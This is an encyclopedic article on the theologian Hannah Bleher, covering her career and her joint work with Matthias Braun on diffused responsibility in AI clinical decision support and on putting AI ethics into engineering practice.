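# Hannah Bleher and the ethics of AI in medicine

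## Education, posts and publications

Hannah Bleher is a German Protestant theologian and ethicist who works on artificial intelligence in healthcare. She is a research associate in the Department of Social Ethics at the University of Bonn's Faculty of Protestant Theology. She has co-written most of her work on AI, most often with Matthias Braun, who heads the department.

Much of that joint work concerns AI-driven clinical decision support systems (AI-CDSS), which analyse patient data and offer clinicians scores, predictions or treatment recommendations. For example, a program on a hospital ward might read a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and warn the doctor that sepsis is likely. The doctor still has to decide whether to start antibiotics, but now has the program's estimate to consider.

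If the warning is wrong and the patient comes to harm, it is not obvious whether the doctor, the hospital that bought the program or the people who built it should answer for it. Bleher and Braun wrote a paper on this in 2022. A second paper, from 2023, is about the gap between ethical theory and what engineers do, and an earlier essay is about what it could mean to call medical AI trustworthy. Bleher is slightly unusual among the many philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists who have written on these problems, because she is a theologian who has spent years inside projects that develop medical sensors and apps.

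### Studies and posts

According to her University of Bonn staff page, Hannah Bleher studied Protestant theology from 2012 to 2018 in Neuendettelsau, Erlangen, Stellenbosch (South Africa) and Tübingen, and earned a Diplom, an older German degree roughly equivalent to a master's. Throughout those years she held scholarships from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democratic party, and from the Evangelisches Stift, a Protestant college for theology students in Tübingen.

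In 2018 Bleher became a researcher at the Chair of Systematic Theology II (Ethics) at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). Systematic theology is the branch of theology that covers doctrine and ethics. From March 2020 she worked in SMART Start, a project on sensors and digital care in pregnancy, and from 2021 in EmpkinS, a much larger research centre for sensors that measure body movement. Between November 2021 and October 2022 she also belonged to a young researchers' group at FAU on the ethics and governance of emerging technologies. She started her first post at Bonn in November 2022.

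The following year, Bleher received the Zia fellowship "Visible Women in Science", run by the publishing house of the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit*. A jury of 25 experts from various disciplines chooses the fellows. The fellowship supports a career rather than rewarding a particular piece of research. *Visible Women in Science*, an announcement by BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg, a university with its own fellow, describes a one-year programme, launched in 2022, that helps women gain a lasting place in science. The second round opened in November 2023 with 21 fellows, and its topics included science communication and career paths.

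Since 2024 Bleher has also been a ministry trainee in the Evangelical Church of Württemberg, the regional Protestant church around Stuttgart, while keeping a research post at Bonn. Trainees in the German Protestant churches preach, teach and do pastoral work under supervision between their theology degree and ordination.

The dates given for some of these posts are inconsistent. The University of Bonn staff page lists Bleher as a researcher in the department from November 2022 to September 2024 and as a research associate there "since 2024", with no month, so the two posts may overlap. Another entry places her EmpkinS post at Bonn from 2021, a year before she moved there. The same page gives two end dates for SMART Start: September 2022 in the list of posts and 2024 in the biography. The project list in her Erlangen research record, FAU's *Hannah Bleher*, gives her dates in SMART Start as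 1 March 2020 to 31 January 2024. This is only weak evidence for the later end date, because the project as a whole has the same dates and the university may have copied them.

Her doctoral thesis examines compromise from the perspectives of theological ethics and political theory. It was apparently unfinished in December 2025, judging by the staff page at the time, and was probably still in progress in spring 2026. In April 2026 the department's staff list, the University of Bonn's *Team*, still listed her as a research associate without a doctoral title. The missing title doesn't prove that the thesis was unfinished, because German universities commonly let candidates use the title only once the thesis is in print. Eva Maria Hille, a colleague and frequent co-author, had no title on that list either, and by October 2026 the department's home page, the University of Bonn's *Department of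 (Social) Ethics*, reported a research prize for Hille's doctoral dissertation on bias in healthcare AI.

### A theologian among engineers

Many German state universities have theology faculties, which train clergy and teachers of religion and teach ethics as a standard subject. Social ethics is the branch that deals with institutions and shared rules more than with individual conduct. The social ethics department in Bonn's theology faculty works mainly on technology. Its researchers study how new technologies, such as radar sensors, change institutions and forms of social life, and how people might shape those changes responsibly.

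The University of Bonn describes the department's methods as empirical and "analytical-hermeneutic". The second term roughly means analysing and interpreting concepts. The group examines whether a norm or concept that people already rely on still guides them once a new technology arrives. If it doesn't, they rework it and then try to develop options for action. Bleher's papers on responsibility and trust fit this pattern well. The programme, as the department describes it, does not depend on religious premises.

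An ethicist can join an engineering project when the consortium applying for the money includes an ethics chair among its partners, as happened with SMART Start. The German Federal Ministry of Health funded the project, and the partners at FAU and its university hospital were engineers, obstetricians, psychiatrists, health economists and theological ethicists, including Peter Dabrock and Matthias Braun. FAU's *Smart pregnancy* (2020) put the grant at about 3.2 million euros over two and a half years. The figure had risen to 3.54 million by June 2023, when the team presented its work to the health minister, Karl Lauterbach, an event recorded in FAU's *SMART Start at the Data for Health Conference 2023* (2023). The project began in March 2020 and was due to end in August 2022, but it was extended to the end of January 2024, according to FAU's funding entry, *SMART Start*.

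The project aimed to move parts of routine antenatal care from the clinic to the home. In Germany, doctors and midwives record the results of pregnancy check-ups in a paper booklet, the *Mutterpass*, which is easy to lose or damage. FAU's *SMART Start*, the health management chair's project description, centres on a smartphone app with a digital *Mutterpass*, where women could enter their own blood pressure, weight and urine test results from home. At the launch, the hospital planned a first clinical study with 500 participants, who would use smartwatches, a contraction monitor and portable ultrasound probes at home. The team hoped the software would one day derive recommendations for all foreseeable situations in a pregnancy, which would bring it close to an AI-CDSS.

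The doctors had a reasonable case for trying this. As FAU reported at the time, Germany had more than a thousand maternity wards in 1991 and only about 700 by 2020, so some women live far from a specialist. Patrick Stelzl, the senior physician in charge of the medical side, argued that time saved on routine examinations would go to complicated pregnancies, and denied wanting a substitute for personal contact with doctors and midwives.

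The university announced that it had brought in the ethicists because data protection and ethics would play a major part in how far people accepted the new service. This reason is thinner. It is true that ethics affects acceptance, but people can accept a service that is unfair or unsafe, and an ethicist who studied only acceptance would be doing something close to market research. The ethicists took a wider view of the job. The project's list of results, FAU's *Publikationen*, includes papers on the accuracy of smartwatch heart-rate readings, on urine test strips and on fetal heart signals. It also includes the essay on trustworthy AI and the paper on responsibility, neither of which mentions pregnancy in its title. SMART Start gave Bleher a post, and the questions she and Braun pursued there went well beyond the app.

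Ethics has a more formal place in EmpkinS, short for "empathokinaesthetic sensor technology". EmpkinS is Collaborative Research Center 1483 of the German Research Foundation (DFG), which uses this format for long, multidisciplinary programmes. Its engineers are developing radar, depth cameras and other sensors that register walking, facial expressions, the twitching of small muscles, heartbeat and breathing from a distance. Algorithms then infer the state of the body from its movement. The medical subprojects in the DFG's project description, *SFB 1483*, include hand movement in rheumatic disease, sleep and movement in Parkinson's disease, biofeedback for people with depression, contact-free measurement of stress, and the condition of palliative patients.

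According to FAU's *DFG provides funding for research into empatho-kinaesthetic sensory systems* (2021), the first grant was 11 million euros for four years of a programme that its planners expect to last twelve. Ethics is one of five research areas, alongside sensor hardware, signal processing, body modelling and medical interpretation. Braun and Dabrock head its single subproject, "Ethics in and by Design", and the DFG describes the purpose as responsible research and ethical use of the technology. The applicants probably wanted this because a sensor that can estimate stress or illness from across a room raises questions about consent that a blood test hardly does.

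FAU dates Bleher's membership of EmpkinS from July 2021 to June 2025, exactly the centre's first funding period, but the Bonn staff page still described her as working in EmpkinS in December 2025. Some of the centre's work continued after June, as FAU dates one subproject, on feared movements in people with chronic back pain, to July 2027. EmpkinS also reported that its members met in March 2025 to plan a second funding phase.

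### The collaboration with Matthias Braun

Braun studied biology and Protestant theology and worked on the ethics of synthetic biology before turning to digital medicine. According to the University of Bonn's *Matthias Braun receives ERC Starting Grant* (2022), he led the young researchers' group at Erlangen until September 2022 and took up the chair of social ethics at Bonn on 1 October. Bleher's post at Bonn began a month later. His grant from the European Research Council, 1.5 million euros over five years, funds research on digital twins, computer simulations of a person's organs or bodily functions that might predict the course of a disease. Braun is also a research associate at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics.

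The department's bibliography, the University of Bonn's *Publications*, lists Braun as first author of the 2021 essay on trust, "A Leap of Faith", with Bleher second and Patrik Hummel third. Bleher is first author and Braun second on the two papers that followed, "Diffused responsibility" (2022) in *AI and Ethics* and "Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice" (2023) in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, so Bleher probably led these two papers, but the order of names doesn't show who had which idea, and the arguments belong to both.

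Bleher and Braun wrote "Diffused responsibility" in Erlangen, before either had moved to Bonn. It is one of the results of SMART Start, although its running example comes from breast cancer treatment rather than pregnancy.

Bleher and Braun also wrote "Tackling Structural Injustices: On the Entanglement of Visibility and Justice in Emerging Technologies" (2023) in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, with Braun as first author and Bleher second, followed by Hille and Jenny Krutzinna. Hille's path has been close to Bleher's. According to the University of Bonn's page *Eva Maria Hille*, she has a theology degree from Erlangen, joined the same young researchers' group in September 2021 and started an EmpkinS post at Bonn in January 2023. In 2026 Hille was first author, and Bleher second, of a qualitative study of attitudes to contactless AI sensors in healthcare among five stakeholder groups.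 Their co-authors include engineers and medical researchers from EmpkinS.

### The range of the publications

The publication list in FAU's *Hannah Bleher* has thirteen entries, two of them for the same 2026 study. Only some of the entries are conceptual work on AI ethics, namely the papers with Braun and a few conference contributions. In a conference contribution from 2021, Bleher wrote alone about consent and how patients can keep control of their health data when AI systems process it.

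Her empirical work comes out of the two engineering projects, and she is usually one of many authors. A 2023 user study of SMART Start's digital maternity record lists Michael Nissen first and Bleher fourth. A 2024 analysis of smartphone pregnancy apps in *BMC Pregnancy and Childbirth* has twelve authors, with Nissen first and Bleher sixth. Her place in these lists suggests that she contributed to a team's work, and it is not a reason to treat the findings as her own position on digital care.

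A smaller part of Bleher's work concerns teaching. In 2023, she published a chapter with Max Tretter and M. Tischendorf on the "Digital Ethics Lab", a course concept in which students learn by doing their own research, with the aim of making them more self-determined in a digital world. In 2022, she and Hille presented methods of AI ethics at a summer school in Madrid on AI, ethics and human rights. The title of their presentation, "Navigating AI Ethics to Practice", anticipates the subject of her 2023 paper with Braun.

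Bleher's theological writings have little to do with medicine. They include a 2021 conference paper on what the Lutheran theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer's Christ-centred ethics implies for public theology, which addresses society at large and not only the church. Bleher also published a piece on populism in 2022. In 2025 she and Denise Wallat contributed a chapter to a volume on solidarity in feminist theological ethics, which Bleher also co-edited. They start from the philosopher Judith Butler's idea of grievability, that societies mourn some deaths publicly and pass over others, and that the difference shows whose lives count. The chapter's focus on people whom others fail to see is close to that of the *American Journal of Bioethics* piece on visibility and justice, and is probably the clearest link between her theology and her technology ethics.

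## Who is responsible when AI supports a clinical decision

Much of the writing on AI and responsibility is about responsibility gaps. A gap arises when harm occurs and no one had enough control or knowledge to be fairly responsible for it. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, argue that this is the wrong place to start. When a doctor uses an AI-CDSS and a patient comes to harm, there are usually several people who might be responsible, and a gap appears only if nobody sorts out which of them is. They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

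1. An AI-CDSS changes how clinicians decide. Its output rests on correlations that even its developers struggle to explain, and it brings developers, software companies and the people behind the training data into the decision.
2. When harm follows, there is therefore more than one plausible answer to the questions of who caused it, who is to blame and who must pay. This is diffusion of responsibility.
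3. Diffusion can end with nobody answering for the harm, but it can also lead to a fairer arrangement than the old one.
4. The outcome depends on how people manage the diffusion. A gap is a product of bad management and is not inherent in AI-CDSS.
5. Hospitals, developers and lawmakers should therefore manage diffusion early, before there is a gap to bridge.

Premise 4 carries most of the weight, and it is also the easiest to dispute.

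### The digital tumor board

A tumor board is a meeting at which oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons review a cancer patient's results and agree on a treatment plan. Bleher and Braun's running example is a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer, a machine-learning model that Yang, Fasching and Tresp published in 2017. The model learns from doctors' past decisions about surgery, radiation and systemic therapy (drugs that act on the whole body). For a new patient, it calculates how probable each option is from the patient's data, the records of earlier patients and the features of each treatment. It gives the doctors a recommendation score and lists similar earlier cases.

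Because the model was trained on doctors' decisions, a high score for surgery means roughly that doctors have tended to operate on patients like this one. It could easily be misread as meaning that surgery gives her the best chance of survival. Bleher and Braun say little about this difference. They concede that it is unclear how the model would fit into a working day, or how exactly it would improve on the ordinary meeting.

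### Diffusion, gaps and bystanders

Bleher and Braun use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe a situation in which several agents could be responsible and there are several possible ways to attribute responsibility. This can happen without AI. In a German hospital, for example, the head physician is legally responsible for the department, the management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can still sue the attending physician personally for malpractice, so one botched treatment may involve all three.

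The term comes from social psychology, where the best-known example is the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency together may each feel too little responsibility to help. Bleher and Braun are interested less in what people feel and do than in how others assign responsibility, which can be unclear even when everyone involved is conscientious.

The problem of many hands is closer to Bleher and Braun's idea of diffuse responsibility. It arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who did what. Bleher and Braun treat this as one source of diffusion. They also follow the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh in including "many things", the linked programs and devices that play a part. But responsibility can be diffuse even when only two people are involved, if one must give the patient an explanation and the other must compensate her.

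There are roughly two camps on whether responsibility gaps exist. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise his argument that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that machines that go on learning make both very difficult, so society must give up either the machines or the responsibility. They think this is too fatalistic, but they find four gaps where Matthias found one. People may be unable to blame anyone, unable to explain their own decisions to each other, unable to get an explanation from public bodies, or not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm.

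Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that AI does not create a responsibility gap. He points out that people routinely assign responsibility in messy situations, and that the law makes owners answer for damage by their pets even when they had no direct control over the animal. Bleher and Braun adopt Tigard's view that responsibility takes many forms, but they think gaps can occur. They treat these gaps as a serious but not inevitable danger, describing them as "products of mismanaged diffusions of responsibility".

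### Two hard cases

Bleher and Braun apply the idea to two cases. In the surgery case, the digital tumor board recommends an operation instead of radiotherapy. The clinician disagrees but follows the recommendation because the system has always been right before. The patient's health made surgery risky, and she suffers significant harm.

When a clinical decision made with AI support is wrong, the cause can be unclear. The learning process may have gone wrong, the training data may have included too few similar patients, or someone may have entered the patient's details incorrectly. On moral responsibility, Bleher and Braun ask whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable for a decision the clinician would not have made without the system. Legally, the patient may have claims against the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them, depending on the contracts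 between them.

This case is a good example of diffused responsibility, but it doesn't show much of a responsibility gap. The traditional view, which Bleher and Braun trace to Aristotle, is that responsibility requires control and knowledge. The clinician had a fair amount of both, since they doubted the recommendation and were free to reject it. It is still an open question how much of the blame should be shared by others, such as a hospital that left its doctors no time to question the software.

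Responsibility is harder to assign when the historical data are biased. The software runs as it should, and clinicians use it correctly and interpret its scores sensibly, but some group of patients, perhaps older or overweight women, still gets worse recommendations. The cause is the data, which record the decisions of many doctors over many years, and no single doctor produced the bias. Nobody at the bedside did anything morally wrong. To make a legal claim, a patient would first have to notice that her treatment was worse than it should have been, which is difficult to see from a single case, and then show that the data were the reason.

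Bleher and Braun ask who is to blame in this case and leave the question open. In their description the users acted correctly, but the developers may still be at fault, depending on whether they checked how well the system worked for different groups. If an ordinary test would have revealed the bias and they didn't run one, they were negligent and there is no responsibility gap. If no reasonable test would have revealed it, a patient was injured and nobody did wrong, which is the situation that worries people who believe in such gaps.

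Bleher and Braun cautiously argue that the need for an explanation depends on the context and that some black boxes may be acceptable. Explainable AI, whose workings people can follow, might help settle the causal questions. Bleher and Braun see its appeal, since a patient who knows the grounds for a recommendation can contest it. But they draw on an objection from the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that doctors' own decisions are often no easier to explain, because they mix experience, associations and causal evidence. London would prioritize proof that a system is accurate and reliable over explanations, which can themselves mislead. Bleher and Braun add that most patients take a drug without knowing its biochemistry, and that few clinicians know how the image-recognition software for CT scans works.

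London's standard is harder to apply to the digital tumor board than to software that reads CT scans. A validation study can check whether the software finds tumors that are really there. Checking the tumor board against past decisions would show only how accurately it imitates doctors, including their biases. To meet London's standard, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes, which takes much longer.

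### Grounds and remedies

Bleher and Braun rest their account on three ideas about responsibility. The most basic is that human life is vulnerable. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, they describe responsibility as a response to another person's claim. If nobody could suffer injury or disregard, there would be no need for anyone to take responsibility. A fair arrangement therefore has to consider the person who was harmed as well as the person who might be at fault, and it should spare patients the further injury of having no one listen to them. (Vulnerability returns in the authors' 2023 framework for putting ethics into practice.)

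They also hold that taking responsibility always involves "daring", because no one can foresee every consequence of an action. They cite the American philosopher John Dewey and the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the subject of Bleher's 2021 conference paper. Any way of assigning responsibility is also open to revision. Parents are responsible for less as a child grows up, and doctors' responsibilities would change if a system began to advise patients directly.

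Bleher and Braun propose remedies for different stages of a clinical decision. At the design stage, they want "controllability options" that let people monitor the system and intervene. These include dynamic consent, which lets patients keep deciding how others use their data. Where people and machines interact, they want patients to participate by helping to develop the technology from the outset, and later through a service, possibly an app, that gives them legal, medical and technical advice and collects their feedback.

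For the outcome of the decision, Bleher and Braun propose fault management, which assumes that errors will happen. It needs clear standards of liability and a working complaints procedure, and it should settle how far doctors have a right to make mistakes, especially when they choose not to use the system. Bleher and Braun also ask for "spaces" where someone acknowledges the harm and forgiveness is possible. This is probably the most theological passage in the paper, although they don't present it that way. On this basis they hope for risk pooling, in which several parties share the liability and its costs according to the degree of risk in each situation.

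### Is a gap only mismanaged diffusion?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's paper predates Bleher and Braun's, but it contains a serious difficulty for premise 4. In a large network of designers, programmers, users and regulators, each person may have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. If every excuse is good, listing the people who might be responsible doesn't help, because no amount of management afterwards will make any of them blameworthy.

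One of Bleher and Braun's two possible answers is controllability options, which would give people more knowledge and control in advance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would partly agree, since they think a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable system into use can be culpable for what it does. This approach narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't cover harm that careful monitoring would have missed.

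The other answer is "daring". A hospital that adopts the digital tumor board could accept responsibility for consequences it can't foresee. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) similarly argue that people can fill the gap by voluntarily taking responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for. But they accept from the start that black-box medical AI creates gaps. Premise 4 is therefore too strong. It is plausible for liability, since lawmakers can always decide who pays, and for cases in which someone was careless, but it fails for blame when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

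None of these writers discusses Bleher and Braun's definition of diffusion, which seems too broad. It covers attributions of responsibility that are "manifold, uncertain, or not consolidated" in social or legal structures. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong dose because a pharmacist printed the wrong label. They may share the responsibility, or only one of them may be responsible and nobody knows which, or the hospital's rules may not cover the situation. All three cases count as diffusion, but the first calls for sharing the costs, the second for investigating the error, and the third for writing a new rule. Bleher and Braun admit that diffusion is nothing new, but a concept that fits most hospital errors can't by itself show what AI adds.

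Maximilian Kiener sharpens a similar idea in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck, and the parents can demand that the driver answer for his part in it. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes or contributes to a harm that they had a duty to guard against is answerable in this way. In the biased-data case, both the developers and the clinicians would owe the patient an answer, even if they had all been careful.

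Kiener doesn't cite Bleher and Braun, but he describes a dilemma that they also face. Holding everyone responsible is impractical, and holding only a few people responsible is arbitrary and unjust. Bleher and Braun reasonably say that no single scheme will suit every system. Still, a hospital director who turned to their remedies after the surgery case would learn whom to listen to and what to set up, but not whom to hold responsible. Kiener doesn't make this criticism.

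Other authors have tried to be more specific. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*, Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025) used a 2021 statement by the German Medical Association's ethics commission to tabulate who is responsible for what. Physicians check whether a recommendation is plausible and are responsible for the whole diagnosis and treatment, while hospitals choose the systems and train the staff. The statement did not assign responsibility for maintaining and protecting the systems, and Ziethmann and colleagues suggest giving it to the manufacturers. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* is more definite about costs than Bleher and Braun, and holds that software companies should share both the moral responsibility and the costs with clinicians and hospitals. These proposals are less subtle than the 2022 paper, but a hospital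 could put them in a contract.

### European liability law since 2020

The EU documents that Bleher and Braun discuss date from 2020 and earlier, and the law has since become clearer on who pays. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products that come onto the market after that date.

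The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make it easier to sue developers and users of AI for negligence. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend mainly on national law. With a new system, the patient in the biased-data case could sue the manufacturer without finding out who had been careless, though she would still need some evidence of a defect. The patient in the surgery case might also have to argue that the clinician was negligent.

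### Evidence from doctors and patients

Bleher and Braun wanted empirical studies of how clinical decisions change. An experiment has since tested whether the way people divide responsibility affects diagnostic quality. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups on an online platform and analysed the results of 96. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from the Chinese medical licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

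A control group received no instructions about responsibility. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and AI developers shared it equally. A "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
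| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group beat the control group by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but its poor match between confidence and accuracy almost certainly wasn't (p < 0.001). Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who shared responsibility may have left some of the thinking to the AI. That would be what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, but it remains a guess because Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

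There are other reasons for caution. The physicians knew which rule applied to them, and no real patient or lawsuit was involved. Each group had only 24 people, a surprisingly even split for simple randomisation followed by nine exclusions. The dynamic group may also have done well simply because it was prompted to think again at a useful moment.

Still, the experiment gives some support to Bleher and Braun's view that management matters, since everyone used the same AI and only the rules about responsibility differed. The results are less encouraging for telling doctors that they share responsibility, but risk pooling doesn't require that. A hospital could share the costs of an error with the manufacturer and still tell its doctors that the decision is theirs. That message alone probably wouldn't achieve much, though, since the full-responsibility group did no better than the control group.

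Patients seem to want one responsible person. In *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues (2025) report on three online focus groups held with 18 patients in Germany in 2021 and 2022. The participants discussed imagined systems for surgery, kidney disease and ventilation at home, and placed responsibility mainly with the clinician. One said, "whoever has the decision has the responsibility". They also had a practical reason, which was that patients can talk to a doctor but might have to prove that a device was at fault in a claim against its manufacturer. Schneider and colleagues recruited through self-help groups, whose members are probably more involved in their care than most patients.

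Dutch interviews from 2020 and 2021 gave similar results. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 20 patients and 10 of 11 cardiologists would leave full responsibility with the clinician. Only four patients wanted clinicians and developers to share it. Some of the cardiologists nonetheless doubted that it was fair to hold clinicians fully responsible when a system is neither transparent nor perfectly accurate.

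Bleher and Braun want patients to have a say in how responsibility is distributed, but patients may ask for less of it to be shared. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, another focus group study, some participants worried that shared accountability would leave patients unsure who was responsible for their care. One of the German patients wanted the surgeon alone to be liable, so that patients would never have to pursue a manufacturer for damages. Risk pooling could largely meet that wish if patients claimed damages from the hospital, which then split the cost with the manufacturer.

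## Turning AI ethics into engineering practice

Engineers would have to build several of the remedies that Bleher and Braun proposed in 2022, such as controls that let people monitor an AI-CDSS and intervene. Few engineers have much training in ethics, and much of the advice available to them consists of lists of principles. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, from a wide range of public and private bodies. The lists overlap considerably, and many include justice, transparency and the avoidance of harm.

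Critics complain that ethical principles for AI have had little effect. A developer who reads that AI should be fair and transparent still doesn't know which data to collect, or what to do if the fairer model is harder to explain. Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI development lacks several things that make principles work in medicine: common aims, a professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and ways of holding people to account. Others suspect companies of "ethics washing", or publishing principles to look responsible or put off regulation. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) attributes the principles' limited effect to frameworks that rarely go into detail about selecting data or monitoring a system after release, and *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) treats the problem as a central issue in the literature.

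### The theory–practice gap

Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, describe a theory–practice gap, a mismatch between theoretical discussion of AI ethics and what engineers do. Its possible causes include weak incentives, too many competing tools, and the distance between ethics and engineering as disciplines. Some writers think the main thing missing is operationalization, or turning the principles into working steps. Others think it is regulation, or a translation of ethical ideas into terms engineers can use.

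Bleher and Braun treat these three as entangled, which is plausible because a company with no legal duty to look for bias has little reason to pay someone to work out how. But their paper is conceptual, and they don't try to measure the gap or present any data on what engineers do.

They ask three questions about each of three well-known approaches to AI ethics: what it counts as practice, what it counts as theory, and what connects the two. They work back and forth between general ideas and particular texts, a method they take from "wide reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles, their judgments about cases and their background theories until these fit together. They judge each approach mostly by a few leading publications, and they say that the three don't cover the whole field.

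As an illustration, imagine a hospital team that is building a radar sensor to hang above the beds on a geriatric ward. It tracks breathing and movement without touching the patient, and alerts the nurses when someone seems about to get up and fall. Many of the patients have dementia and can't give informed consent, but they are also among those most likely to fall. (The example is invented and doesn't come from Bleher and Braun.)

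### Embedded ethics

In embedded ethics, an ethicist joins the development team, ideally as a full member and from the planning stage. McLennan and colleagues want the team to decide early how often the ethicist and the developers will meet, who makes the final decisions and what happens when they disagree. The ethicist then looks for points where people are unsure or divided about what is right, compares them with similar problems in the literature, and offers the team several defensible options. Ideally, the team also publishes its reasoning. One model is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who has worked for years in a Harvard bioengineering institute, where she joins lab meetings and helps draft research protocols.

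On the imaginary ward, the ethicist might notice at a weekly meeting that the radar also picks up visitors and nurses. After a workshop with the engineers and the nursing staff, the team decides that the sensor will stop recording whenever a second person is near the bed.

On Bleher and Braun's reading, practice is the engineering process and the ethical problems that arise in it. Theory is the ethicist's professional judgment, so it enters the project through the ethicist's participation rather than through a document. Discussion between the ethicist and everyone else involved, especially in workshops, connects theory and practice.

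The approach depends heavily on the ethicist. Bleher and Braun object that it gives no clear criteria for ethical decisions, so similar cases could have quite different outcomes. Another ethicist on the same ward might have worried about false alarms and never asked about visitors. Ethicists could also use their position to push a team towards their own views, or they could be ignored, particularly in a company that needs to make a profit. Being ignored seems the more common danger, since the ethicist usually has the least say over the budget.

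### The ethically aligned approach

In an ethically aligned approach, developers start from agreed principles and look for tools to put them into effect. The main example in the 2023 paper is the work of Jessica Morley and colleagues, who in 2020 matched existing tools to five principles and to the stages of developing a machine-learning system. The principles were doing good, avoiding harm, justice, respect for autonomy, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand the system and know who answers for it). A developer can look up which tools might help with a given principle at a given stage. For justice at the testing stage, the team on the ward might choose a tool that compares the sensor's error rates for men and women, or for thin and heavy patients.

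In this approach, the principles are the theory, the use of tools during design is the practice, and the tools also link the two. Morley and colleagues didn't want to impose principles from above, so they drew on Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in open discussion. Bleher and Braun acknowledge this, but point out that the principles still set the direction of the discussion.

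Their main objection is that the approach doesn't justify its choice of principles or explain which should take priority when they conflict. The principle of doing good favors switching the sensor on for every patient at risk of falling, while respect for autonomy means asking first and accepting a refusal. If a patient with dementia refuses but can't follow the explanation, no testing tool can settle which principle should take priority. The team would need to explain why autonomy matters and whether it matters in the same way when a person doesn't understand the choice. Bleher and Braun accept that the political bodies behind the principles had reasons for them, but developers often adopt the principles without those reasons.

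This objection is sound, though the paper's example of a conflict is not very convincing. Bleher and Braun suggest that if the law made companies disclose their algorithms, the economic damage to the maker of, say, shopping recommendation software might be out of proportion to the benefit, so explicability would conflict with justice. Many people would call that a conflict between transparency and a commercial interest.

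### Value Sensitive Design

Value Sensitive Design (VSD) has been prominent in engineering ethics for about 30 years. Teams that use it combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and repeat them as the design develops. They identify who is affected and which values are at stake, find out what those people think, and examine how the design helps or harms those values. They then translate each value into a standard, and the standard into a design requirement. For example, if interviews on a hospital ward show that patients care about dignity, the team could set the standard that nobody should watch a patient undress, and then require that the nurses' screen show an alarm but never the outline of a body.

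Value sensitive design (VSD) rests on the premise that technology is never neutral, because people build values into it whether they mean to or not. Bleher and Braun therefore identify VSD's theory with the values inherent in a design and its practice with the whole design process, with the design requirements connecting the two.

One weakness of VSD is how projects choose stakeholders. Bleher and Braun cite a 2018 study by Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann, which found that VSD projects did not identify stakeholders accurately. If the team forgets the patient in the next bed, the design won't account for that patient's values. VSD also lacks a way to tell good values from bad ones. A hospital manager might sincerely value knowing how many minutes each nurse spends at a bedside, and the method gives the team no basis for deciding whether the sensor should help with that.

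The other weakness is that VSD has only loose ties to law and politics. Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel have proposed human rights as a common guide. Bleher and Braun answer that well-being, care or sustainability may matter too, and that the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI are more specific to their context. Their reply is rather weak, because someone who treats human rights as a minimum can agree that other values matter.

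The paper's summary gives each approach its own fault, but the body of the paper argues that all three fail to justify their judgments. The approaches are also easier to combine than the comparison suggests. McLennan and colleagues, for example, start from the traditional principles of medical ethics and expect embedded ethicists to help with value-sensitive designs. The faults are therefore most serious for a team that relies on only one approach.

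### Affects, justifications and governance

Bleher and Braun propose a "meta-framework" of three dimensions that any approach to AI ethics should consider. They base it on critical theory, a tradition that began with the Frankfurt School, studies how power shapes ideas and institutions, and aims to free people from domination. They adopt its view that theory both guides practice and grows out of it, and its concern with whose views are heard.

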